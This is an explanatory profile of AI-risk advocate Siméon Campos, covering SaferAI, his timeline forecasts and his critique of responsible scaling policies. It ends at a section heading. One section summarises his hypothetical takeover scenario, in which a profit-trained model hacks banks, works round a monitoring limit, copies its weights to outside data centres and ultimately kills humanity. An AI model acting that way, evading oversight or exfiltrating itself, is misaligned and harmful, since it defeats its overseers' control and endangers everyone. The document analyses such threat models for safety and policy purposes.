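# Siméon Campos on catastrophic AI risk, timelines and the need for binding rules

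## Who Siméon Campos is and where he has stated his views

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris that wants AI developers to manage risk the way aviation and the chemical industry do. Since 2022 he has argued in public that AI could match or exceed people soon, that it could cause a catastrophe, and that companies' own safety promises are not enough to prevent one. He has made this case in forum essays, a newsletter, talks, policy papers and many short comments. Some of these carry SaferAI's name as well as his own, and by 2026 he no longer ran SaferAI. How closely a document represents his own views therefore depends on its date and who else signed it.

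### Courses, a newsletter and SaferAI

In 2021 Campos spent a year at a start-up building products on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to the Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, a biography it also used for his 2024 fellowship there. He co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that has trained hundreds of students in AI safety. Its ML for Good course is a residential camp where about twenty people share a large rented house, learn machine learning, write code together and discuss the history of AI and its harms, according to EffiSciences' *ML for Good*. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, Campos writes as simeon_c and says that he "created" ML for Good. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), who organises AI safety events in Paris, also describes himself as its founder, so the two probably share the credit.

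In April 2023 Campos launched *Navigating AI Risks*, a newsletter whose first issue was about slowing AI down. SaferAI was founded the same year. At first he ran it as executive director without a salary and lived on other grants, according to its page on Manifund, a site where donors publicly explain their grants. One of those donors, Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, gave SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left to distribute. Gleave thought it had quickly become a "reputable and informed source" on AI risk management, but worried that fast growth, inexperienced leaders and a wide spread of projects would strain it.

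Standards took up much of SaferAI's effort. When a law requires developers to manage risk, a technical standard sets out the steps that count as doing so, which gives its drafters a good deal of say over what the law requires in practice. Campos is a technical expert at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, and at CEN-CENELEC, their European counterparts, according to the OECD profile *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI describes the European committee JTC 21 as in charge of writing the technical specifications of the EU's AI Act. Campos's colleague James Gealy holds the drafting posts. He co-leads the European standard on AI risk management and edits an international one on testing language models, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Campos's title of expert gives him standing in these debates but does not show that he wrote any particular clause.

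SaferAI also grades AI companies on how well they manage risk. It developed these ratings under Campos's direction, according to his OECD biography. OECD's *Henry Papadatos* credits Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, with having "spearheaded" them. Both can be true, but a grade is not necessarily Campos's own judgment of a company.

### Leaving the executive post

Campos was still running SaferAI in the summer of 2025. The organisers of a Singapore conference on AI introduced him as its founder and chief executive that April, in SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that FAR.AI published on 19 August, Campos (2025) called SaferAI "the organization I founded that I'm running". The OECD now gives his role as founder and board member. His LessWrong biography once read "@SaferAI"; the current version refers to SaferAI in the past tense and names a new project,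 and the comments beneath it discuss events of 2026. He therefore gave up the executive post between the middle of 2025 and 2026, but the evidence doesn't show exactly when.

Papadatos most likely leads SaferAI now. He is a co-author of all three of the publications that SaferAI put out between July and September 2026, the latest of them by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and he appears for SaferAI in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The doubt is that he already held the title of managing director while Campos was executive director, so the title alone doesn't settle who took over. Siméon Campos wrote none of the three publications. (The Campos Zabala among the authors of the July paper is somebody else.)

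His profile describes his new work as "building symbolic world-models at scale for inference-time safety". A world model is an AI system's internal representation of how its surroundings work. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, links the idea to systems that must anticipate change and decide under uncertainty. "Symbolic" means that the representation consists of explicit statements, equations or code that a person could read, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers. "Inference time" is when a finished model is in use, rather than being trained.

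Campos most likely means a large, legible model of the world that can predict what an AI's proposed action would do, so that a person or a program can block harmful actions. He gives only one line, without naming the project or any partners or results, so this remains an interpretation. A separate proposal on the same forum, *Research Agenda*, gives some idea of the ambition. It aims for a world model that people could study much as they would "understand a vast complex codebase", and acknowledges that making such a model safe is hard in itself. Campos has been interested in the approach since at least February 2024, when he shared a British research agency's plan for "provably safe" AI, which also relies on a formal model of the world to check what an AI does.

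### AGI, timelines and catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Campos uses the term often and without a fixed definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Euronews (2025) defines it more briefly as AI "that surpasses human intellect". The two could arrive years apart, or almost together if AI speeds up its own development, and a forecast that doesn't distinguish between them is hard to judge as right or wrong.

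Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until either exists. A careful timeline is a set of probabilities for different dates, such as a 10 per cent chance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within ten. Two people with the same median date can still disagree widely about the probability for the next few years. That probability has practical importance for Campos, who argued in a December 2022 essay that different timelines call for different AI governance strategies.

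Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. One main route is misuse, where someone uses AI to cause the harm, for instance by building a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where an AI pursues something its makers did not want and they can no longer stop it.

An estimate of catastrophic risk is ambiguous unless it specifies the size of the harm. A "10 per cent risk of catastrophe" could refer to a thousand deaths or to human extinction, which differ by a factor of about eight million. In his 2025 talk, Campos gave an example of a company's risk estimate that does specify the harm: odds of "somewhere between like 1 and 10%" that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. He meant this as an illustration of the format, not a forecast. European law also uses the term "systemic risk". Campos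 listed four such risks that companies must manage by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This category is broader than catastrophe, since manipulation can do serious harm without killing anyone.

### Promises and rules

A company can change or drop a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development if their systems came near set danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026). The companies had written these commitments themselves, and the reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts".

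A binding rule is a requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the subject of Campos's 2025 talk, sits somewhere between the two. No company has to sign it. But it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding, and a company that refuses to sign, as Meta had at the time, still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Campos expected the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties, to press Meta by stages and perhaps, after a year or eighteen months, to fine it 3 or 4 per cent of its global revenue. (The Act's ceiling for such models is 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher.)

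Campos thought the difference already showed in how companies behaved. From talking to their representatives, he gathered that the Code ranked far above the promises AI companies had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Outsiders can't check this impression, because the conversations were private. He also had a stake in the matter, because SaferAI had taken part in the work on the Code that he was calling "a major success". But he counted the removal of whistleblower protection from the final draft among the Code's biggest failures, and he doubted that the EU alone could make the most reluctant companies manage risk well.

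### The sources in date order

Most of the dates below come from the list of simeon_c's LessWrong posts. He seems to have had co-authors on the posts that the list does not credit to him alone.

| Date | Document | Kind | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | *Is GPT3 a Good Rationalist?* | Forum essay | Campos |
| December 2022 | *AGI Timelines in Governance* | Essay on forecasts and strategy | Apparently shared |
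| April 2023 | *Request to AGI organizations* | Public appeal for views on a pause | Apparently shared |
| April 2023 | *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* | Scenario essay | Campos |
| July 2023 | *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* | Article for the OECD | Campos, perhaps with others |
| October 2023 | *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* | Critique of company policies | Campos |
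| January 2024 | *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* | Critique of one policy | Campos |
| April 2024 onwards | Short posts and replies on LessWrong | Comments | Campos |
| March 2025 | *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Research paper | Apparently shared |
| August 2025 | Talk on the EU Code of Practice | Talk with questions | Campos |
| 2026 | Essay on a dominant AI power | Forum essay | Campos |

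Forecasts with a number and a date are the easiest of these to check. Campos made one in the talk, when a listener asked what effects he expected from the Code. He guessed that companies would have to be fulfilling about 75 per cent of its commitments by mid-2026. That date has passed, so anyone who knows what the AI Office has required since could check his guess. A scenario essay is harder to test because it describes one way events might go, and its author may think it worth describing without thinking it likely.

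In talks and interviews, people can be asked follow-up questions, but they speak from memory. Campos told the same audience that he thought xAI's policy had no provision for stopping at all, then added that he was "not a hundred percent sure". A remark like that is decent evidence of his general impression of xAI, but not of what its policy contains. His written critiques are more dependable on such details because he had the documents in front of him. But each deals with the policies as they stood when he wrote, and companies revise them. His October 2023 attack on responsible scaling policies, in which companies tie further AI development to safeguards of their own choosing, can't be assumed to apply to the 2026 versions.

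Campos's comments are his quickest statements and have the least context. In one he writes, "Right, I had missed that. That's a good argument indeed", but his profile shows the reply without its date or the argument that persuaded him. A comment can show a judgement he held on one day, sometimes in blunter terms than he would use in an essay. Press quotations are similarly limited, and a journalist has also chosen which sentence to print. Campos has appeared in *TIME*, *Le Monde* and Euractiv, according to his OECD biography.

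Joint documents need more caution as evidence of Campos's own views. He signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on what AI may do. So did the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai and the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, according to the call's *Individual Signatories*. People with such different positions can agree on a demand and on very little else. Campos's essays can also describe other people's beliefs. His 2026 essay *Will There Be an AI Hegemon?* gives his account of beliefs that might lead people at Anthropic to expect a single company to dominate.

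The same care applies to co-authored research papers and to anything SaferAI publishes in its own name, unless Campos has separately endorsed the point. He has endorsed the March 2025 framework, recommending it in a LessWrong comment as a source for the risk-management concepts he wants AI companies to adopt. By August 2025, though, he was also saying that the Code of Practice had "largely improved upon" it. There is no such endorsement of SaferAI's publications from July to September 2026, so they are evidence only of SaferAI's views.

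## Interviews and forecasting essays: how soon, and how bad

In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Campos argued for short timelines in an interview with *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's AI podcast. Part of his argument concerned AI that writes code. Much of AI research is programming, so a model that programs well can speed up the development of its successor. He also claimed that regulation is easier if timelines are short. This sounds counterintuitive because legislatures are slow. The essay he published two months later contains one argument for the claim and one against it.

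### AGI before and after 2030

The December 2022 essay was a reply to Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, who had argued that the right actions mostly don't depend on timelines. Campos thought they did when timelines differed by more than a couple of years. The essay is also credited to Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote it up after Campos explained his ideas to her. He then partly rewrote it.

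Campos compared a world where AGI arrives within about five to ten years with one where it takes fifteen to twenty or more. The dividing line was 2030, partly because it is easy to remember.

| | If AGI comes before 2030 | If AGI comes after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | An organisation already trying in 2022 (85%) | More companies are in the race (90%), and some governments (80%) |
| Computing power | Supply is still centralised (60%) | There are more suppliers (90%) |
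| States | National policy has no strong positive effect (70%) | China is likelier to lead than it would be before 2030 (85%) |
| What to favour | A security mindset in AI companies (85%), outreach to senior researchers and motivated young people (80%), corporate governance (75%), not publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | General community building (90%), an AI safety community in China (80%), work with national governments (65%) |

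The percentages don't all measure the same thing. The 85 per cent is the probability that an organisation already trying to build AGI will succeed first, assuming AGI comes before 2030. If the chance of AGI before 2030 were 40 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that it comes by then and that such an organisation builds it would be 0.85 × 0.40, or 34 per cent. Campos called his own timelines "fairly short" in the comments, but the essay gives neither a median date nor a probability of AGI before 2030.

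The figures for strategies are comparisons. The 60 per cent on publicity is his confidence that keeping quiet is a better idea under short timelines than under long ones. He could hold that view and still think it a poor idea under both. One commenter complained that such a number leaves out how much better the strategy is, which is what people most need to know. That seems right, because a funder choosing between community building and corporate governance can't do much with 90 per cent and 75 per cent if neither figure measures the size of the benefit. Campos replied that vague probabilities at least showed how sure he was and made it easier to disagree with him. He also warned in the essay that he expected to revise a significant portion of its claims.

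A commenter took Campos's 85 per cent figure for China to mean he was confident that China would be ahead in seven years. Campos replied that he wasn't, and put the chance of China catching up by 2035 at about 35 per cent. The 85 per cent meant only that China had a better chance later than sooner.

He based the two central estimates on the accumulated expertise needed to build very large models, including private libraries of code and tricks. A newcomer could hardly match that within a few years, so if AGI came soon, it would probably come from one of the fewer than fifteen companies already working on it. On this argument, short timelines would make governance easier, because there would be fewer companies to persuade and fewer chip suppliers to work through.

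On the other side, Campos argued that governments would be slow to act. Advocates first have to move public opinion, then politicians, and he thought a shift large enough to bring in the US government would probably take more than seven years. By a "strong" measure he meant something like forcing labs to disconnect their most advanced models from outside networks and confine them during training. Plenty of serious regulation would fall short of that.

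### Work on the companies, and keep quiet in public

He concluded from this that people who expected AGI soon should concentrate on AI companies. A researcher at DeepMind or OpenAI who began to take the risk seriously, he reasoned, would do more safety work and less work on making models powerful, and would improve the odds that the first AGI was safe. He thought some of the top labs' governance teams were sincerely worried and deserved help.

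Campos advised against publicity because a campaign about the danger of AI might persuade governments to join the race. It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. He limited this advice to a time when governments knew little about AGI. He thought that once they were already discussing it, talking about accidents was probably a good strategy.

A novelist about to publish a book on AGI risk objected that governments and companies already knew what was at stake, and that researchers would change course only if society came to see reckless AI work as shameful. Campos replied, unusually sharply, that policymakers had no idea what was going on, and that very few people at an industry summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3. He guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, whereas a country like France could put in $50 billion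 on its own. He urged the novelist to talk to people in industry and policy before publishing. He also thought public understanding was close to impossible, and pointed to climate change, where many people's first response is to recycle and eat organic food.

Campos had a point about the money, but the condition he had set was already ceasing to hold. ChatGPT was three weeks old when the essay appeared, and he said in the same exchange that deployments in 2023 might make almost everyone who mattered aware of AGI. By April 2023 he was publicly asking AI companies for their views on a pause. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because he had advised keeping quiet only until that awareness spread.

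### What the commenters pressed him on

One commenter objected to "having a timeline" instead of a spread of probabilities, since moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. On that view, Campos's preference for high-variance plans, which accept a greater chance of failure for a greater chance of a large success, is dangerous. With a realistic spread, the harm such plans do if AGI comes late can outweigh their benefit if it comes early, even though they look good to somebody who is sure AGI is close.

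Campos accepted this for large funders, who should hedge, and said he would like them to pay for safety work in China despite his own timelines. For a single person or organisation, he thought planning for every date at once was too demanding, and that it was better to choose a year and aim to have solved one's part of the problem by then. His example of useful variance was funding a badly needed organisation whose founders are good but not ideal, instead of waiting two years for better ones. That is easy to defend and much less risky than the reckless gambles the commenter feared. But the essay's general rule, that the best strategies have more variance when time is short, doesn't distinguish between the two, and Campos conceded that it wasn't good advice for everyone.

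Campos and one commenter disagreed more strongly about governments. The commenter compared AI with cyber weapons, which private firms largely develop but which states fund, regulate and direct, and argued that governments could therefore shape AI before 2030 without anything like the Apollo programme. Campos replied with a rough theory that officials can sometimes do ambitious things when nobody is watching an issue, but that governments do the least that will satisfy voters and powerful interests once the public and the press care. He expected governments to do the minimum on AI. He made an exception for the EU, which he thought was more insulated from daily politics, though he doubted that its rules would reduce the worst risks from British and American companies.

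Another commenter objected to the corporate strategy itself, writing that companies adopt costly safeguards when a powerful state makes them a condition of market access or threatens fines and jail, not because activists have "asked them nicely". Asking might work on a well-funded research lab that didn't yet need to make a profit, but the commenter questioned how long that would last. Campos called the points good, especially the one about profit, and agreed that small start-ups could become worrying if scale was all it took to build AGI. He offered no counter-argument on whether companies would act without compulsion. It was the best objection anyone made to the essay, and within a year he was arguing for public rules himself.

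Campos narrowed his claim about national policy. He told one critic that a 30 per cent chance of a strong effect was "still quite a lot". He complained that too many people worked on national policy and too few on the companies, but he hadn't meant that anyone should stop working on policy.

### The 2022 estimates in December 2026

None of the estimates for AGI before 2030 has a final score yet, because they all depend on whether AGI arrives by then, but some of the reasoning behind them can be checked.

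Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and all three were building large models in 2022. This fits Campos's 85 per cent estimate well, and he was right that incumbents' experience would be hard to beat. His ranking of the labs was less accurate. He put OpenAI and DeepMind first, then the big technology companies, then new labs such as Adept, Inflection and Cohere, but he left out Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

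Short timelines look much more plausible than they did. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would pass 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in nine or ten months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. These results support the part of Campos's 2022 case about AI that codes. They are weaker evidence about AGI as a whole, because most of the tasks involve software and succeeding half the time is not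 enough for many jobs.

The estimate about governments is the hardest to judge. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks, until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats this and related steps as licensing in practice, although the president's June order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Campos had expected a government under public scrutiny to do the minimum, and the forced withdrawal went further than that.

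The order to Anthropic still falls short of his definition of strong, since the government acted on models that had already been released and did not make any lab isolate a model during training. His estimate also required the effect to be positive, and a brief withdrawal doesn't show that anyone became safer. The order therefore does not contradict his 70 per cent estimate. But it does fit the prediction of the commenter who drew the comparison with cyber weapons, who expected governments to regulate and direct AI once anyone came near an advanced system. That commenter had doubted that progress would get so far by 2030.

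His confidence in the companies has aged worst. He favoured working with OpenAI and DeepMind partly because their leaders had expressed commitments to safety, but both companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

### A takeover in five phases

Campos wrote most of *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* at about the same time as the essay, but published it the following April. He starts from a few technical assumptions and imagines how a model of roughly human ability could end up killing everyone, but gives no probability for the scenario.

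The scenario begins with an American company called Magma, which trains a language model using far more computing power than anyone has used before. The model first learns from human and machine-made text, then from feedback on a huge range of tasks, including browsing the web and writing large programs. Magma also trains it to find its own weaknesses, which helps the company's auditors. As a side effect, the model becomes superhuman at hacking and learns what defences surround it.

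In the second phase, Magma trains the model to maximise a company's profit, first in a simulation and then in the real world through a firm called AI Test LLC. The model has internet access and very little supervision. Magma uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, so the model becomes more likely to repeat anything that makes money.

The model breaks into a small Nigerian bank and earns more than it had in weeks of dealing with slow humans, and training reinforces the behaviour. It moves on to several more small banks. When a monitoring system limits how many requests it can send, it looks for a way around the limit. It finds twelve American data centres with enough powerful chips, gains administrator access to one in Montana after an hour, and starts a copy of itself there. The copy attacks US banks with ransomware, and another copy in China starts trading and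 manipulating markets.

About twenty hours after the first hack, Magma's developers notice that their model is sending almost nothing but files to a single address. They find that the files are instructions for the copy. It takes a couple of hours to switch off the original and eight more to persuade the US government to shut down the data centre in Montana. Meanwhile, the S&P index falls 12 per cent, recovers 8 and drops another 7. Ten hours of investigation then reveal further copies in China, Iran and Europe.

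In the last phase, the United States can't get the other governments to shut those copies down. The copies in China and Iran have agreed with their hosts to destabilise American society in exchange for computing power. Epidemics begin within a week. After two weeks, the most advanced system can design robots to replace human workers, and it pays people to build them. Then it kills the remaining humans so that nothing can limit the amount of money in AI Test's bank account.

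Campos drew two lessons from the exercise. The first, which he hadn't clearly seen before, was that an AI could exploit rivalry between states. The second was that a model of only human-level ability would almost always need to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a data centre its makers don't control. Keeping the weights safe from the model might therefore be an extremely promising defence, if anyone could work out how. This fits the story, in which every human response comes too late once the copy in Montana exists.

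A critic who praised the detail was still "extremely skeptical" of takeover by language models, mainly because of the second phase. The critic argued that engineers struggle to simulate the world well enough to train a walking robot with six motors, and that a simulation good enough to teach a model to run a company would amount to simulating the whole world. The critic also thought it reckless to reward a model for breaking its own safeguards, and doubted that anyone would release such a system without watching it closely.

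Campos replied that language models learn from such varied material that they can apply what they learn to similar situations, whereas robots depend more on exact physical detail. He granted that training a model to attack its own safeguards wasn't very likely, but thought companies would do it if it were useful. Some engineers he had asked about supervision told him they sometimes left a training run unwatched for a day. His first answer looks better now than it did in 2023, given how much real software work models can do, but METR's results don't settle whether they can run a business.

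The critic might have pressed harder on the ending. Campos explains almost every move up to the Montana break-in, including what the model gains from it. But he gives the epidemics one sentence and no cause, and the system goes from hacking its first bank to designing a robot workforce in about two weeks. A reader can accept the first three phases as a plausible route to a very bad cyberattack and still see no reason to expect extinction. The scenario also relies throughout on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same means, such as money and power. Campos wasn't certain of this theory. The posts listed for simeon_c include a September 2023 question about why developers couldn't simply train the tendency away in the short term.

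### Why fear of misuse can speed up a race

In the scenario, nobody at Magma wants to hurt anyone. A week after publishing it, Campos wrote about people who fear deliberate harm more than such accidents, in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (2023). He argued that if the head of an AI company worries mostly about misuse and believes the company is morally better than its rivals, it makes sense to race. He was describing where that worldview leads and said he wasn't endorsing it.

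The reasoning has three steps. First, whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, so a company that distrusts its rivals should build it first. Second, weaker systems might let many people build biological weapons or launch massive cyberattacks before anyone has a "defensive AGI" that could stop them through deterrence and surveillance, so a responsible company would want to shorten that period. Third, jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards, are hard to prevent, so a company has reason to release as little as possible to the public while moving as fast as it can internally.

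For anyone who fears accidents, the same race is close to the worst possible outcome. Companies would patch problems with the easiest fix that worked and have no time to learn how their models worked inside, so they might miss a model that was deceiving them. Restricting access can limit misuse, but it doesn't help when the model itself is the danger. Campos noted that, apart from speed, the two camps could agree on nearly everything, including audits, licences and controls on computing power.

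When asked, Campos said he worried more about accidents than misuse. He thought that solving the problem of accidents would also take care of misuse before AGI, but that misuse would become a major worry again once someone had built an AGI that did what its makers wanted.

Beneath the post, Greg Colbourn argued that the way to stop a race was to convince the racers it was suicidal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. He argued that even with a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover, winning would still bring a real and perhaps enormous benefit, and a company might think its own extra speed added very little to the danger. But the public has every reason to reject a 10 per cent risk that a company takes on its behalf. If Christiano is right, appeals to the companies' self-interest won't reliably stop them, and someone else has to set the limit. This is a serious problem for Campos's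 December advice to concentrate on the companies.

Campos was more hopeful about what could come after the danger. In Foresight Institute's *Governing AI for Good* (2024), a podcast interview about good futures, he said that safe AGI could prevent a catastrophe and also offer "a very promising pathway into a eucatastrophe", meaning a sudden turn for the better. A podcast listing dates the episode to 16 August 2024, while Foresight Institute's website gives 14 January 2025, probably the date the page was added. His hope depends entirely on the AGI being safe. It is also in tension with his account of the race, because a company that expects its own AGI to prevent catastrophes has one more reason to hurry.

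Colbourn put the risk of doom at 50 per cent or more, and probably closer to 99. Christiano based his argument on figures of 10 and 50 per cent. Campos gave no overall probability of catastrophe in that discussion, in the scenario or in the December essay. He clearly took extinction seriously. He told the novelist that a badly judged book could "substantially" raise "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but didn't say from what level. The 1 per cent in his October 2023 critique of company policies concerns only ASL-3 systems, one tier in Anthropic's scheme, so it isn't an estimate of the overall risk.

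## Critiques of company policies: why he finds voluntary commitments insufficient

Campos aimed his newsletter, *Navigating AI Risks*, mostly at policymakers. He wrote the April 2023 issue on slowing AI down with Henry Papadatos and Charles M, according to *A living list of slowdown/halt AI requests* (2023). It covered a six-month pause in training the largest models, a complete shutdown, and a conditional slowdown that would last as long as safety failures and high risks persisted. It also covered the usual difficulties, namely that coordination is hard and China could benefit.

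The same month, he co-wrote *Request to AGI organizations*, a public appeal that asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to publish their views on a pause, but not to pause. An open letter of 22 March had called for a pause, and as far as Campos and his co-authors knew, none of the three companies had responded. The appeal also suggested that a company might offer to pause if a rival accepted certain conditions.

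That autumn Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), itself a kind of conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had developed the idea with ARC Evals, now called METR. Campos spent a few dozen hours reading the documents and talking to people involved. On 25 October 2023 he published his assessment, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*.

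### The missing steps

Campos had by then worked on AI standards for about ten months, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars, and had been reading about nuclear safety. He found that dangerous industries follow much the same procedure. A firm first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until every risk is within the limit. It then keeps monitoring the risks and reports to the people who bear them. The firm has to show that the danger is low, so "we don't know" counts as a failure.

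RSPs describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, but they leave out the first step, which is to state how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. ARC's example of a dangerous ability was making most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why the threshold should be most of them and whether 10 per cent would be fine, which nobody can answer without a stated risk tolerance.

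Campos also found the word "unlikely" too vague. Anthropic had said that a model in its ASL-3 tier was unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the outside world or steal its own weights. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. If it then happened, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

His other main complaint about method was that RSPs had no systematic way to look for unfamiliar dangers. He noted that the engineers at Chernobyl hadn't thought their accident was possible. He wanted companies to keep testing for dangerous abilities, but as a way to monitor known risks.

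Campos compared the policies with ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, while admitting that many specialists consider it weak. It is probably too weak for the use he made of it. The standard lists "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity" among the acceptable responses to a risk. A company could follow ISO 31000, write down a tolerance of 1 per cent a year for catastrophe, and carry on. A nuclear operator can't choose its own limit, because a regulator sets it. The comparison therefore supports the case for law more than it supports this standard.

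### What 1 per cent would mean

Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. In the essay, he reported answers above 1 per cent and as high as 5, given how poorly anyone could then measure what models can do. Elsewhere in the essay, he attributed a 1 per cent "catastrophic" risk, which is not the same as a risk of extinction, to several experts he had talked to. He didn't say how many people he asked or how they reached their figures.

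Campos thought that if the figure was right, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more honest name than "responsible scaling". He compared the figure with numbers for reactor core damage in nuclear power, the only industry for which he gave numbers.

| Nuclear benchmark | Annual chance of core damage, per reactor | How many times larger 1 per cent is |
|---|---|---|
| US regulator's limit for designs | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
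| US utilities' requirement | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Best plants in operation | About 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
| Plants expected within a decade | Almost 1 in 10 million | Almost 100,000 |

These limits apply to each reactor separately. A hundred reactors that just met the regulator's limit would together have about a 1 per cent chance of core damage each year. But core damage is a far smaller harm than the one Campos had in mind. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction comes to about 80 million expected deaths a year.

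The total depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers. If AI let an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That is a serious risk, but it is thousands of times smaller than a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so Campos should have treated the two risks separately.

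Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest model was low. Nothing on the scale Campos feared has happened in the year and a half since, which is very weak evidence against his figure. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through eighteen months without a catastrophe would still be 98.5 per cent. Someone who had considered annual risks of 1 per cent and 1 in 10,000 equally likely should now give the higher one a 49.6 per cent chance of being correct. Nobody would be left to record the catastrophe if it were extinction, and ruling out a 1 per cent annual risk with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

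Direct measurement hasn't settled how high the risk is either. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 that even after a large randomised trial the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high and had not been able to show that it was low. Campos would count that as a failure, because he puts the burden of proof on the company.

### The "white knight" and the better name

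Under ARC's proposal, a company could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had run out of other ways to stop them. It would have to admit to its board, its employees and the state that it was no longer scaling safely. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it defeated the purpose of the commitment. He argued that every company thinks it is one of the good ones, and that a government so inattentive that it needs a company to step in won't do much to restrain that company. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

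Campos found another gap in Anthropic's wording. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" when its safety work fell behind, so it could keep that promise by delaying a release while it trained larger models internally.

He also complained that the framework let companies promise a lot and deliver little. ARC had described something that could be strict in principle, but companies could adopt weak versions of it. Anyone who criticized a weak version would hear that it was only the first and that later versions would be more ambitious. Campos asked for evidence that any field had ever improved this way within five years. He said aviation had improved over decades, "crashes after crashes".

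The name "responsible scaling" also implies that scaling will continue whatever the tests find. Campos proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, with a notice at the top that the company had made these promises alone, in the middle of a race, and couldn't show that they were enough. A second document would set out what would be enough, for governments to put into law. He suggested that companies could also promise to adopt those stronger measures if every other large developer did, provided there was reliable enforcement and an exemption from antitrust law.

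Campos wanted an independent panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to check Anthropic's claims by estimating how likely China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran was to steal an ASL-3 model in a given year, and what might follow. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* has since done part of this, collecting expert estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The experts expected the added risk from LLMs to fall almost to baseline if companies kept model weights private and blocked jailbreaks, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their orders.

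Campos wanted the law to require developers to measure their risks, deal with them, and publish the remaining risk and how they calculated it. This could be drastic in practice, though it sounds modest, because he expected the result of an honest assessment to be "stop". He told one commenter that the risk would be too high to scale up fully general language models with access to tools by more than a factor of 10,000.

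The same commenter objected that nobody can put an upper limit on the risk from a system nobody understands, and that wrong numbers are worse than vague words. Campos partly agreed. He expected the first estimates to be overconfident, as they had been in nuclear power, and wanted to check them against detailed scenarios. But he thought good forecasters would give wide ranges, which would reveal how little they knew. His argument is the stronger one, because a regulator can use an honest range of 0.01 to 5 per cent as evidence that the company cannot demonstrate safety.

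### Do voluntary policies help or hinder the law?

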